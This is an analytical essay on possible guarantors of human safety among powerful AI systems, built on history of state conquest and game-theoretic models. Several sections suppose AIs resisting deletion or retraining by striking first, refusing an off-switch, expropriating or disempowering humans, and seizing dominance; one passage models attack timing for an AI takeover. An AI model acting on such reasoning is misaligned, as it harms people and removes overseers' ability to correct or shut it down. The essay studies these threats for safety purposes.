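# What could guarantee human standing among many powerful AI systems

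## Why the weak might need a guarantor

Humans have standing when their lives, property and territory are secure, they have a say in the decisions that affect them, and stronger parties accept that they may not take these things away. Today the stronger parties are other people, in governments, armies and large companies, but that may change. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that can replace human labour across most of the economy, and some researchers expect superintelligence to follow, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People living among several such systems would be somewhat like a small country with large neighbours.

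A guarantor is a party or arrangement with the power and the motive to stop others from taking away a weaker party's standing. Small countries have sometimes had one, and a police force does this job for a shopkeeper. For humans among powerful AI systems, there are four main candidates: a single dominant AI that protects people, a coalition of several protective AIs, defensive AI that humans control, and a treaty with real enforcement. The first question is whether people need a guarantor at all, and the history of states gives one reason to think they do.

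Small states have been much safer since 1945 than they were before. One explanation is that a hegemon, a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for the others, protected them. If that protection is why small states survived, then humans among stronger AIs also need something to protect them, though it need not be a hegemon. This argument fails if the explanation is wrong or if small states are a poor model for humans among AIs.

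### Two readings of 1945

In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although the world then had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), an earlier statistical study, found that violent state death "virtually ceases" after 1945. The later cases Fazal names include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and the occupations that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

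On one reading, the United States brought this about. It came out of the war much stronger than its allies, helped to write the ban on conquest into the UN Charter, and saw enforcing the ban as part of keeping the world stable. Fazal argues in *State Death* that the United States imposed the constraint, and warns that a shift in American power or preferences could make violent state death common again. On this account, a would-be conqueror leaves a neighbour alone because of what others would do if it attacked. For humans, the lesson would be that AI systems will treat them well only as long as something powerful enforces it.

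On the other reading, states came to accept a norm against conquest. Fazal describes some governments as having absorbed this norm so deeply that breaking it has become inconceivable. Others keep to it because they want no more land or because they think stable borders serve them. Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, said in February 2022 that African states had settled for the borders they inherited for the sake of peace, though they were not satisfied with them. If this norm is why small states survived, the task would be to get AI systems to hold a similar one about people, through training or through life under shared institutions, and a guarantor would be useful but not essential.

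Fazal's account falls between the two. Some states obey only because they fear punishment, and in Fazal's view norms need enforcement to last. The most likely history may be that a hegemon enforced the norms first and obeying them became a habit later. That would be little comfort to people facing new AI systems, because no habit would have formed yet.

Other work further weakens the case that a norm reduced conquest, but adds little support for the view that a hegemon did. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) uses fuller data on attempted conquests and finds that attempts on whole states fell away, while attempts on parts of states stayed far more common than earlier scholars had thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small, thinly populated and ungarrisoned piece of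 land and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman concludes that states have grown wary of starting wars, and that most of the evidence for the norm's effect does not hold up. The tactic matters for protecting humans because a patient AI system could also take a little at a time, keeping each step too small to be worth a fight.

Douglas Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, widens the count to "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory whether or not other states recognise them. In the chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which covers only the developing world, Lemke finds that deaths fell after 1945 among the contenders but not among recognised states. This is the reverse of what a norm between sovereign states should produce. It is awkward for the simple hegemon story as well, since the countries most in need of protection do not show the benefit. Two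 further causes that Fazal lists would make both readings less important: nuclear weapons gave the great powers a reason to avoid large wars, and growing trade let countries obtain one another's resources without invading. (Some writers expect trade to protect humans among AIs in the same way, with no guarantor at all.)

The history supports the hegemon reading only in part. Events may soon test it better than the statistics have. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, judges that the norm is now crumbling. If American enforcement fades, continued rarity of conquest would support the norm reading, while states beginning to vanish again would support the hegemon reading.

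The postwar order was good at preserving small states but much less good at letting them govern themselves. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, apart from a few disputed islands. Human standing includes a say in decisions, so a protector that did for people only what the postwar order did for small states would leave out a large part of it.

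### Kuwait and the four tests

Kuwait is the clearest modern case of a guarantor at work. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990 and announced within a week that it had annexed the country. The UN Security Council demanded withdrawal on the first day, imposed a trade embargo a few days later, and in November authorised member states to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February, and Kuwait's government returned. Fazal judges that the war both restored the country's independence and strengthened the norm against conquest.

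Four things had to be true for this to work, and each gives a test for any proposed guarantor.

1. Can it notice a violation? Tank columns had crossed a recognised border, and nobody could doubt what had happened.
2. Can it stop the violation? The coalition was far stronger than Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.
3. Does it have reason to act? Kuwait has oil, Iraqi troops were now on Saudi Arabia's border, and Washington did not want the precedent.
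4. What keeps it from becoming the threat itself? The United States had no claim to Kuwaiti land, its mandate was to get Iraq out, and it depended on partners who would have objected to anything more.

Kuwait is one of the few cases that did well on all four. Ukraine in 2022 did well on noticing and fairly well on motive, but Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Other countries sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send armies. Fazal thinks they were right to hold back, since defending the norm probably did not justify a third world war. A guarantor therefore offers less protection against more dangerous violators.

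Even in Kuwait, the guarantee failed to deter the invasion, which was reversed only after almost seven months of occupation. States can survive this sort of delay. By Fazal's count, about half of those that have died violently since 1816 later came back, though restoring a state does not bring back the people killed in the meantime. If an AI system could do irreversible harm within days, a guarantor that only puts things right afterwards would be nearly useless, and its ability to deter would matter most.

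### The commitment problem

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war to examine why a weaker party might not be able to simply make a deal with a stronger one. In the model, two sides contest a pot of resources, and fighting destroys some of it. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting, so it seems they should always settle.

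Two sides may fail to settle because they disagree about who would win a fight, or because one cannot trust the other to keep the bargain. This second difficulty, called the commitment problem, is worst when power is shifting. A party that expects to be much stronger later can promise today to treat the weaker one well, but both sides know it will be free to break that promise once it is stronger.

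An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. There is a prize of 1 to divide in each of two periods, now and later. If the two sides fight now, the winner keeps both prizes. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.8, but a war later with probability 0.1. Fighting in either period reduces the humans' payoff by 0.2.

| Humans' choice | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
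| War now | – | – | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Peace with no guarantor | at most 1 | 0 | at most 1.0 |
| Peace with a guaranteed later share | at most 1 | 0.5 | at most 1.5 |

The second row shows zero because a war in the later period would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to humans, which is worse than getting nothing. They would not fight, so the AI side could take the whole prize. Even if it handed over everything in the first period, peace would be worth only 1.0 to humans, against 1.4 for attacking while they still can. A guaranteed later share of 0.5 raises the value of peace to as much as 1.5, so humans no longer have a reason to attack.

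The AI side gains from the guarantee as well. If war costs it 0.2 too, a war now is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to it, while the guaranteed peace is worth at least 0.5, so it would gladly promise the share. But in the later period it could gain another 0.5 by taking that share back. A pledge alone doesn't remove that incentive, as Ukraine found with the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which had no enforcer. A guarantor has to make the expected loss from breaking the deal larger than 0.5. A penalty of 1 imposed only four times in ten gives an expected loss of 0.4, which is too little. Noticing, stopping and motive all matter because a weakness in any of them makes the penalty less likely.

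A guarantor can still help humans who are too weak to gain from attacking. With these numbers, once their present chance of winning falls below 0.6, war is worth less to them than the best peace on offer, so they will keep the peace if the terms are generous enough. They still end up with nothing in the later period. A guarantor prevents this peaceful dispossession, just as it prevents a war when humans are strong. Preventing dispossession is probably more relevant to people who already depend heavily on AI systems.

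Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a shift of this kind between humans and AIs: systems improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up the work of improving AI. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because gradual ones leave time to adjust the bargain. States have used force to prevent shifts in power, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Compromise is even harder when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. Goldstein's example is an off-switch, because an AI system that accepts one also accepts being weaker in every later negotiation.

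His main remedies, which act on the two parties themselves, include better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. In the illustration, a limit on growth would keep the later probability from falling to 0.1. But somebody would have to enforce the limit, and that enforcer would be a kind of guarantor.

Having several powerful AI systems creates a further danger, for which the history of states is a closer guide than the two-sided model. Fazal's statistical study found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Lying between two rivals put a state at much greater risk. Each rival feared that the other would seize the land in between, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland in this way from 1772 to 1795. Humans who hold the land,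 energy and computer chips that rival AI systems need could find themselves in Poland's position, even if none of those systems were hostile to them.

### Weingast's dilemma

Whoever can enforce the later share of 0.5 can also take it. The political scientist Barry Weingast described the same dilemma for governments in the 1990s. A state strong enough to protect its citizens' property is also strong enough to confiscate it, but a weak state protects nobody. Weingast looked for the answer in political institutions that would make a government harm its own interests if it breached the limits on its power.

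Greenland is a recent, mild example. It is an autonomous territory of Denmark, and its main protector is the United States, through NATO and a 1951 defence agreement. According to the International Bar Association's *International law*, an article of October 2026, the Trump administration spent more than a year escalating threats to seize the island on grounds of national security. The association's *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order* reports that at Davos in January 2026, President Trump ruled out using force. On 22 September the three governments signed a new agreement that lets the United States build two military bases and expand a third but transfers no sovereignty.

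People disagree about who won. Connor McPartland of the Atlantic Council, quoted by the International Bar Association, credits Denmark's NATO and EU allies with pressing Washington into serious negotiation. Elsa Wyllie, an officer of the association's war crimes committee, calls the pact probably "the least bad" option for Denmark and Greenland. Trump, in The Irish Times' *US to build ‘major military bases’ in Greenland* (2026), says it gives the United States permanent control over security on the island. On any of these accounts, the protector used its position to get something from the party it was protecting. If McPartland is right, a group of other states with enough combined weight restrained it. It is much less clear whether humans would have such allies if their protector were a superintelligent AI.

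### Where the comparison with states fails

Humans run every state. Their leaders want similar things and can imagine being on the losing side, which has made rules of restraint much easier to find. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on obvious lines that apply to both, such as a river, a border, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to save its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. If they have no territory to lose, a norm against taking it would mean little to them. AIs could also develop rules among themselves that leave people out. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) traces a practice of non-conquest back to the empires of the nineteenth century, which were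 then taking over much of Africa and Asia. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which many Indian rulers understood as recognition of their statehood. But it never opened diplomatic missions there, a slight that, in Fazal's account, often preceded an invasion.

The gaps in ability among states are also bounded. A great power has more soldiers and factories than a small one, but its generals are no smarter, and a determined population can make an occupation fail. Fazal notes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims, and that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state is restored. A superintelligence might face no such difficulty. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power because strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is as powerless as ants are against a person stepping on their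 anthill. Beyond that range the commitment problem remains, and the weaker side has nothing left to bargain with. The case for a guarantor is then stronger, but it is also harder to say who could be one.

AIs can also be copied. A country needs about twenty years to raise a new soldier, while an AI system can multiply as fast as hardware becomes available, so a balance of power that looked safe might be gone within months. Coalitions against an aggressor form in good part because separate states have different interests, but a hundred copies of one AI system may all share the same interests, and destroying ninety of them might not deter the rest.

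Humans have an advantage over small states, which have never been able to choose their neighbours' aims or test those neighbours before they grew strong. AI developers try to do both, though their methods are imperfect. This advantage belongs to the illustration's first period, when humans would still win a contest, and any guarantor that depends on it has to be in place before that period ends.

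## Whether humans could be safe with no guarantor

In the example of the two prizes, the AI side could take everything once it was strong enough, because nobody could punish it. But strong parties often leave weak ones something. Rulers have usually taxed peasants rather than taking everything they had, and rich countries buy oil from small states they could easily invade. Several writers have argued on similar grounds that humans could live safely among stronger AI systems without a protector.

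### Why a stronger AI might hold back

The economist Henry Thompson gives the most systematic version in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The AI in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, humans can either do nothing or take it back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cut in the AI's electricity.

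The AI gains most from theft that goes unpunished, less from trade, and least from theft that humans punish, so it will steal only if it expects no punishment. Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it stand. Suppose they would lose 5 by letting it stand. If they would lose 3 by punishing it, they will punish, and the AI, foreseeing this, will trade instead. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will let the theft stand, and the AI will steal.

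In this starting case, humans' guarantor is their own government. Thompson then removes this guarantee by supposing the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and looks for other restraints in three situations, each meant to be bleaker than the last.

Humans might have some protection without a guarantor if they could leave one AI's territory for another's. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control an area and cannot take from one another. An AI that took everything from its residents would drive them to a rival and get little from them afterwards, so it might take less to keep them from leaving. The threat to leave works only if the rival would take less, perhaps because it needs fewer resources or is kinder. It also protects only what people can move, which excludes land and power stations. Those who do move come under an AI that keeps its neighbours out and charges its residents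 for living there. That AI is a guarantor of a sort, but little stops it from taking everything they have.

One AI may dominate, or the AIs may collude, leaving people with nowhere to go. For this case, Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in what the subjects produce. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to keep producing, so it may do better by taxing them.

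Suppose that taking everything is worth 10 to the AI this year and 2 in each later year, while taxing is worth 4 every year. The choice depends on the AI's patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. A gain next year is worth δ times the same gain now, so taxing for ever is worth 4/(1 − δ) and taking everything is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

| AI | Value of taxing | Value of stealing | Choice |
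|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0.9) | 40 | 28 | Tax |
| Short-sighted (δ = 0.5) | 8 | 12 | Steal |

The AI switches from stealing to taxing at δ = 0.75. In general, it taxes if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where S is what it gets from stealing in the first year, s is what it gets from stealing each year after that, and T is the yearly tax. The same condition determines whether an AI skims when people can leave.

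Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it does not age and can back itself up. Training AIs to care only about the short term could remove that patience and make them more predatory, though some researchers hope it would make them seek less power. But even an AI that could live indefinitely has reason to grab what it can now if it expects its makers to replace it or a rival to overthrow it.

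Being taxed by such an AI could be grim. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers slavery, since a patient owner would provide food, health care and education to the extent that these raised the slaves' output. People could stay alive on these terms but lose nearly everything else that makes up human standing.

**The AI has no long-term stake.** An AI may get only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims on the same zinc. It then has no reason to hold back for the sake of future output. Thompson draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa, and has the humans produce only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance for zinc they have not yet produced. If the zinc is worth 6 to it on delivery and ignoring the humans is worth 3, it will pay as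 long as it values a delayed gain at least half as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it ignores them, and they stay poor but alive.

Humans get higher payoffs in the model from prepaid trade than from taxation, although Thompson describes prepaid trade as the bleaker case. This result depends on the AI being able to steal only finished goods, because an AI that could seize the mine or force people to dig would not need to pay anyone.

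Thompson concludes that the worst outcome needs three things at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But changing one number in the example gives the same outcome with a patient AI. Suppose that after seizing the mines it runs them with its own machines and earns 6 a year instead of 2. Stealing is now worth 10 + 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 64 to the patient AI, against 40 for taxing, and no amount of patience would protect the humans. The model excludes this case by assuming that T is larger than s, which means that people must be worth more to the AI as producers than their resources would be without them.

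### Rights for AI systems

Thompson asks what an AI would do under given conditions. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whose work on war and bargaining came up earlier, ask how the law could change those conditions. They start from the fact that an AI system is legally the property of the company that made it. If its goals turn out to differ from the company's, the company may delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would back the company. An AI that can plan would foresee this and have reason to strike first, and humans, knowing that, would have reason to strike even sooner.

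They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

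Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to switch AIs off without need is too fragile a remedy. Humans would still make the AIs work for them but would treat them less harshly, in effect giving them part of the 5,000 payoff that humans get from a one-sided attack. The AIs must receive more than 1,000, or they will rebel. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack. Giving the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no split could meet both, though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AIs would also suspect that humans would take the promise back later, because keeping it leaves humans with a smaller payoff.

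Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce a deal of that size, but if one side broke a general agreement not to fight, there might be no court left to enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring, so both prefer to keep trading.

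This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would in general only raise the number of trades needed, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades will be enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at about 80 per cent or more of this year's. With one trade a year, it would have to value them at more than 99.94 per cent. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger trades would make peace much easier to keep, but patience matters as much here as it does for Thompson.

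Two other features make the peace less secure. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice that signals good intentions. The peace also depends on trade having no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, they would do better to attack then, and so also at the trade before it, and so on back to the first. An AI that could predict when it would stop needing people would be in much the same position, which is the commitment problem again.

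Salib and Goldstein cite research on India as evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they concern people of similar abilities who could not replace each other with machines.

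The proposal still needs guarantors. Like Goldstein's work on war, it covers only AIs of roughly human-level power, and it is meant to keep those AIs from growing much stronger. The rights would come with duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. Somebody would have to detect breaches and collect the penalties. Human courts and police could do this at first, but the duties would offer little protection once AIs could ignore them.

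### Property that AIs also need

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, also wants AIs to have property rights, but for a reason that does not depend on human labour. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs that own things and trade with one another will need to trust that their property is safe. If some of them robbed humans, others would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less. This would give AIs a reason not to rob humans, including those who produced nothing and lived entirely off their assets.

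Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has property worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. One reason they do not, Assadi argues, is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. Assadi's historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories, land and grain. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war was also under way, so the seizures do not explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who ran farms and factories, and robbing people who only own things need not disrupt production in the same way.

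Filan objects that AIs might agree to cut out only those who do nothing useful. Assadi answers that AIs that are useful now will later become obsolete. If there were three grades of AI, the weakest would see what had happened to humans and expect the same once better models replaced it. It might then refuse to work or demand higher pay, which would hurt even AIs that would never become obsolete. Filan suggests that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, and that strong AIs could seize the weak ones' hardware to run more copies of themselves. Fear of being cut out next therefore restrains AIs only if there are many unequal kinds of AI and newer ones keep displacing older ones.

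Assadi recognises that AIs might settle on a different system. A single dominant AI would have nobody to reassure. AIs that were extremely good at acting together might not need property rights to coordinate. AIs might also keep property rights for themselves alone.

That last possibility is the basis of the most serious reply, from *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Two AIs could respect each other's property without accepting that most of the Earth belongs to humans, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Both AIs would gain by dividing the humans' share between them, and they might be able to check each other's honesty in ways humans could not. The supplement compares this to a city whose laws give most of the property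 to mice and require its human residents to obey them, an arrangement that would predictably not last, even if no one knew how it would end.

Assadi thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. On this view, people do not trade with ants because they cannot communicate with them. If they could, they might pay ants to clean pipes. AIs can talk to people, and differences in sophistication need not prevent trade. Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, although he may understand little about how Amazon works. But police and courts protect the ice-cream seller, as the federal government protects Alaskans, so neither example shows that people could be safe without a guarantor. The communication argument also doesn't explain why people feel free to take hens' eggs, although it does explain why they don't hire hens.

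American history supports the reply more than Assadi allows. The Cherokee had taken up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one, yet under President Andrew Jackson the United States took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational because it taught other Native American nations not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. That may be true, but the removal did not make white settlers fear for their own farms, because they could see that the government had taken land from a group they did not belong to. An AI could be equally sure that it would never become human, though less sure that it would never become obsolete.

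Assadi's argument is more convincing if humans and AIs become closely entangled. If both own shares in the same companies and keep money in the same banks, seizing only the humans' property would be difficult and would alarm many AIs. Assadi expects AI to arrive gradually enough for this to happen, and puts the chance of a sudden explosion in software ability at only 5 to 10 per cent. Assadi agrees that expropriation would be more likely if a powerful society of AIs appeared quickly and apart from human institutions.

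### When human labour is worth little

The arguments from production and trade both depend on people having something to sell. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, as do Salib and Goldstein. This is the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse than you at every task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because the half hour she saves is worth $500.

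How an AI would treat people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for more valuable work. If it is short of energy, people compete with it, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. Giving AIs rights would not prevent this.

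Comparative advantage can show that an AI gains more by hiring people than by leaving them alone, but not that it gains more by hiring them than by taking what they own. It also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do a person's job for a few cents a day, an employer will pay the person no more than that.

History has examples of both outcomes. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the population instead, which was worth more to them. British settlers in nineteenth-century Tasmania wanted the land for sheep and had little use for the islanders' work. They killed many islanders in a short war, and the authorities removed the survivors. Assadi considers this the most likely case of total expropriation that made economic sense, and points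 out that the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate. The Tasmanian case also fits the changed version of Thompson's example, in which the resources are worth more without the people.

People could also lose their standing without theft or war. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, companies and culture have served people partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose the power to withhold something institutions need, the same power that protects them in Thompson's case of payment in advance. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do. This can happen without any AI intending harm, because each company or ministry may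 replace people to keep up with its competitors. People might still vote and own shares, but their votes and shares would give them less influence.

A common reply is that people could live on their property, as retired people do now. Retired people are good evidence that people can be safe without working, provided that a guarantor exists. They are weak compared with the rest of society, yet few fear that it will rob them. They have courts and police to protect them, and younger voters who have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

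Property might also give humans less influence over time. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs with 10 per cent, and human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while AI wealth grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, humans would be more than four times as rich as before but would own only about a quarter of the total. They could slow the decline in their share by investing in whatever the AIs invest in, but it would still shrink if they spent more of their income than the AIs did. Small changes in taxes, fees or company rules could reduce it further. Such changes might provoke no response, like the small land seizures that Altman found, and they need not make AIs fear for their own property.

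Another reply is that people could use their own AI systems to notice and resist such changes. This would help if those systems reliably served their users and were strong enough to affect the outcome. But the systems would then be defending human standing, which would effectively make them guarantors.

The result therefore depends mainly on what AIs would gain from people. While human work is valuable to AIs and the AIs are patient, they have reason to bargain, and a guarantor is less necessary. Once human work is worth little, only Assadi's of these arguments still applies. It requires many AIs of unequal ability, none able to dominate, that depend on a shared property system and cannot easily agree on one that excludes humans. People can make some of these conditions more likely by bringing AIs into ordinary law and commerce early, but they cannot ensure that the conditions last. Even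 if they did last, a secure property system would not give people a say in how AIs run the world.

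## A dominant aligned AI as protector

If people cannot rely on property and trade to keep them safe, the hegemon reading of 1945 suggests the most direct remedy, a party so strong that nobody else dares to break the rules. Among AI systems, this would be a dominant AI, meaning a single system, or a set of copies with one goal, that no rival can resist. It would also have to be aligned, meaning that it acts on the goals its makers or users intend. Such an AI would protect people in general only if its makers intended that, and one that faithfully served a single company or government might protect nobody else.

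### Guards and governors

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. The idea appeals to Bostrom because a singleton could solve problems that independent powers cannot, such as arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. If set up early enough, it might also stop a small group from using a technological lead to take everything.

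A dominant aligned AI could protect people without running their lives. Bostrom suggests that it could act as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more intrusive protector. Goertzel expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage, and doubted that governments could keep up. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems and control a vast number of robots. It would try to end disease and scarcity, and would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Goertzel wanted it to give people more time before the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond anything people can follow.

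Goertzel's nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. But the majority rule would do little for a country of ten million people if the other eight billion don't much care what happens to it. And the nanny would hand over to a more intelligent AI, so people would need that AI to be aligned too. A later article on the same idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that holds back the Singularity forever.

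In *Wisdom at the Brink*, the historian Michael Bess (2018) imagines daily life in 2114 under a superintelligent hegemon, a ruling group called the Freedom Party that commands a worldwide network of robots. Poverty has almost disappeared, nuclear war has become impossible, and the robots have caught every group that tried to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. The narrator is grateful for all this. Critics can hold rallies and complain on the radio, but there are no real elections, and the same president has been in office for decades. Bess thinks that a woman who had lived through China's upheavals in the mid-twentieth century might accept this arrangement, while one from an old democracy would call it despotism. People in this world have secure lives and property, but they have lost their say in how they are governed, which is part of human standing.

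Bostrom's subtle enforcer only blocks attacks, while Goertzel's nanny and Bess's Freedom Party govern, so the two kinds of protector would respond differently to the same events.

| Event | Protector that only blocks attacks | Protector that governs |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI seizes a port | Stops it | Stops it |
| A company begins training a possible rival | Must decide whether this is a threat | Can forbid it |
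| Changes in tax and company law slowly move property from people to AIs | Does nothing | Can reverse them |
| A government imprisons its critics | Does nothing | Can free them |

The second row makes it hard to keep a protector limited. If the protector waits until a rival is strong enough to attack, it may no longer be dominant. It therefore has to control who builds advanced AI, which means watching chip factories, data centres and research groups. Even the most modest protector would govern AI development, which may be the most important field in the economy. It would still leave people exposed to the slow losses in the third row. A governing protector could prevent those losses, but only by deciding for everyone how much property and influence people ought to have.

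### How one AI could come out on top

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how an AI might become dominant. In their model, two power-seeking AIs appear one after the other. The first prepares an attack, meaning any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place, and the second prepares a defence. The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time,

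where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The time each AI takes to grow from its creation to the point where it can act does not matter, because the model makes it the same for both and it cancels out. Slow development therefore does not rule out dominance. The formula also favours the attacker. A defender that works exactly as fast as its attacker still loses, because it started later.

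Nobody knows these three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation (SD), which measures the uncertainty. They work out two cases.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | about 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.003 |

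In the first case, the attacker has an average of 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 units of time to spare. The uncertainties combine to a standard deviation of √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3, which is far too small for bad luck to erase that margin. In the second case, the attacker is late by an average of 12 units, since 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and the standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The attacker wins only if the timing is about 2.75 standard deviations more favorable than expected, which happens roughly three times in a thousand. If the lag were 27 instead of 15, the contest would be even. The units could be days or weeks, as long as they are the same for all three times.

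An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of success. If a failed attack left it no worse off than peace, it would attack on any chance at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an AI has more reason to defend when it is unsure whether it is ahead, and when it has many rivals. An AI with an 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would beat all five only about a third of the time, if the contests were independent.

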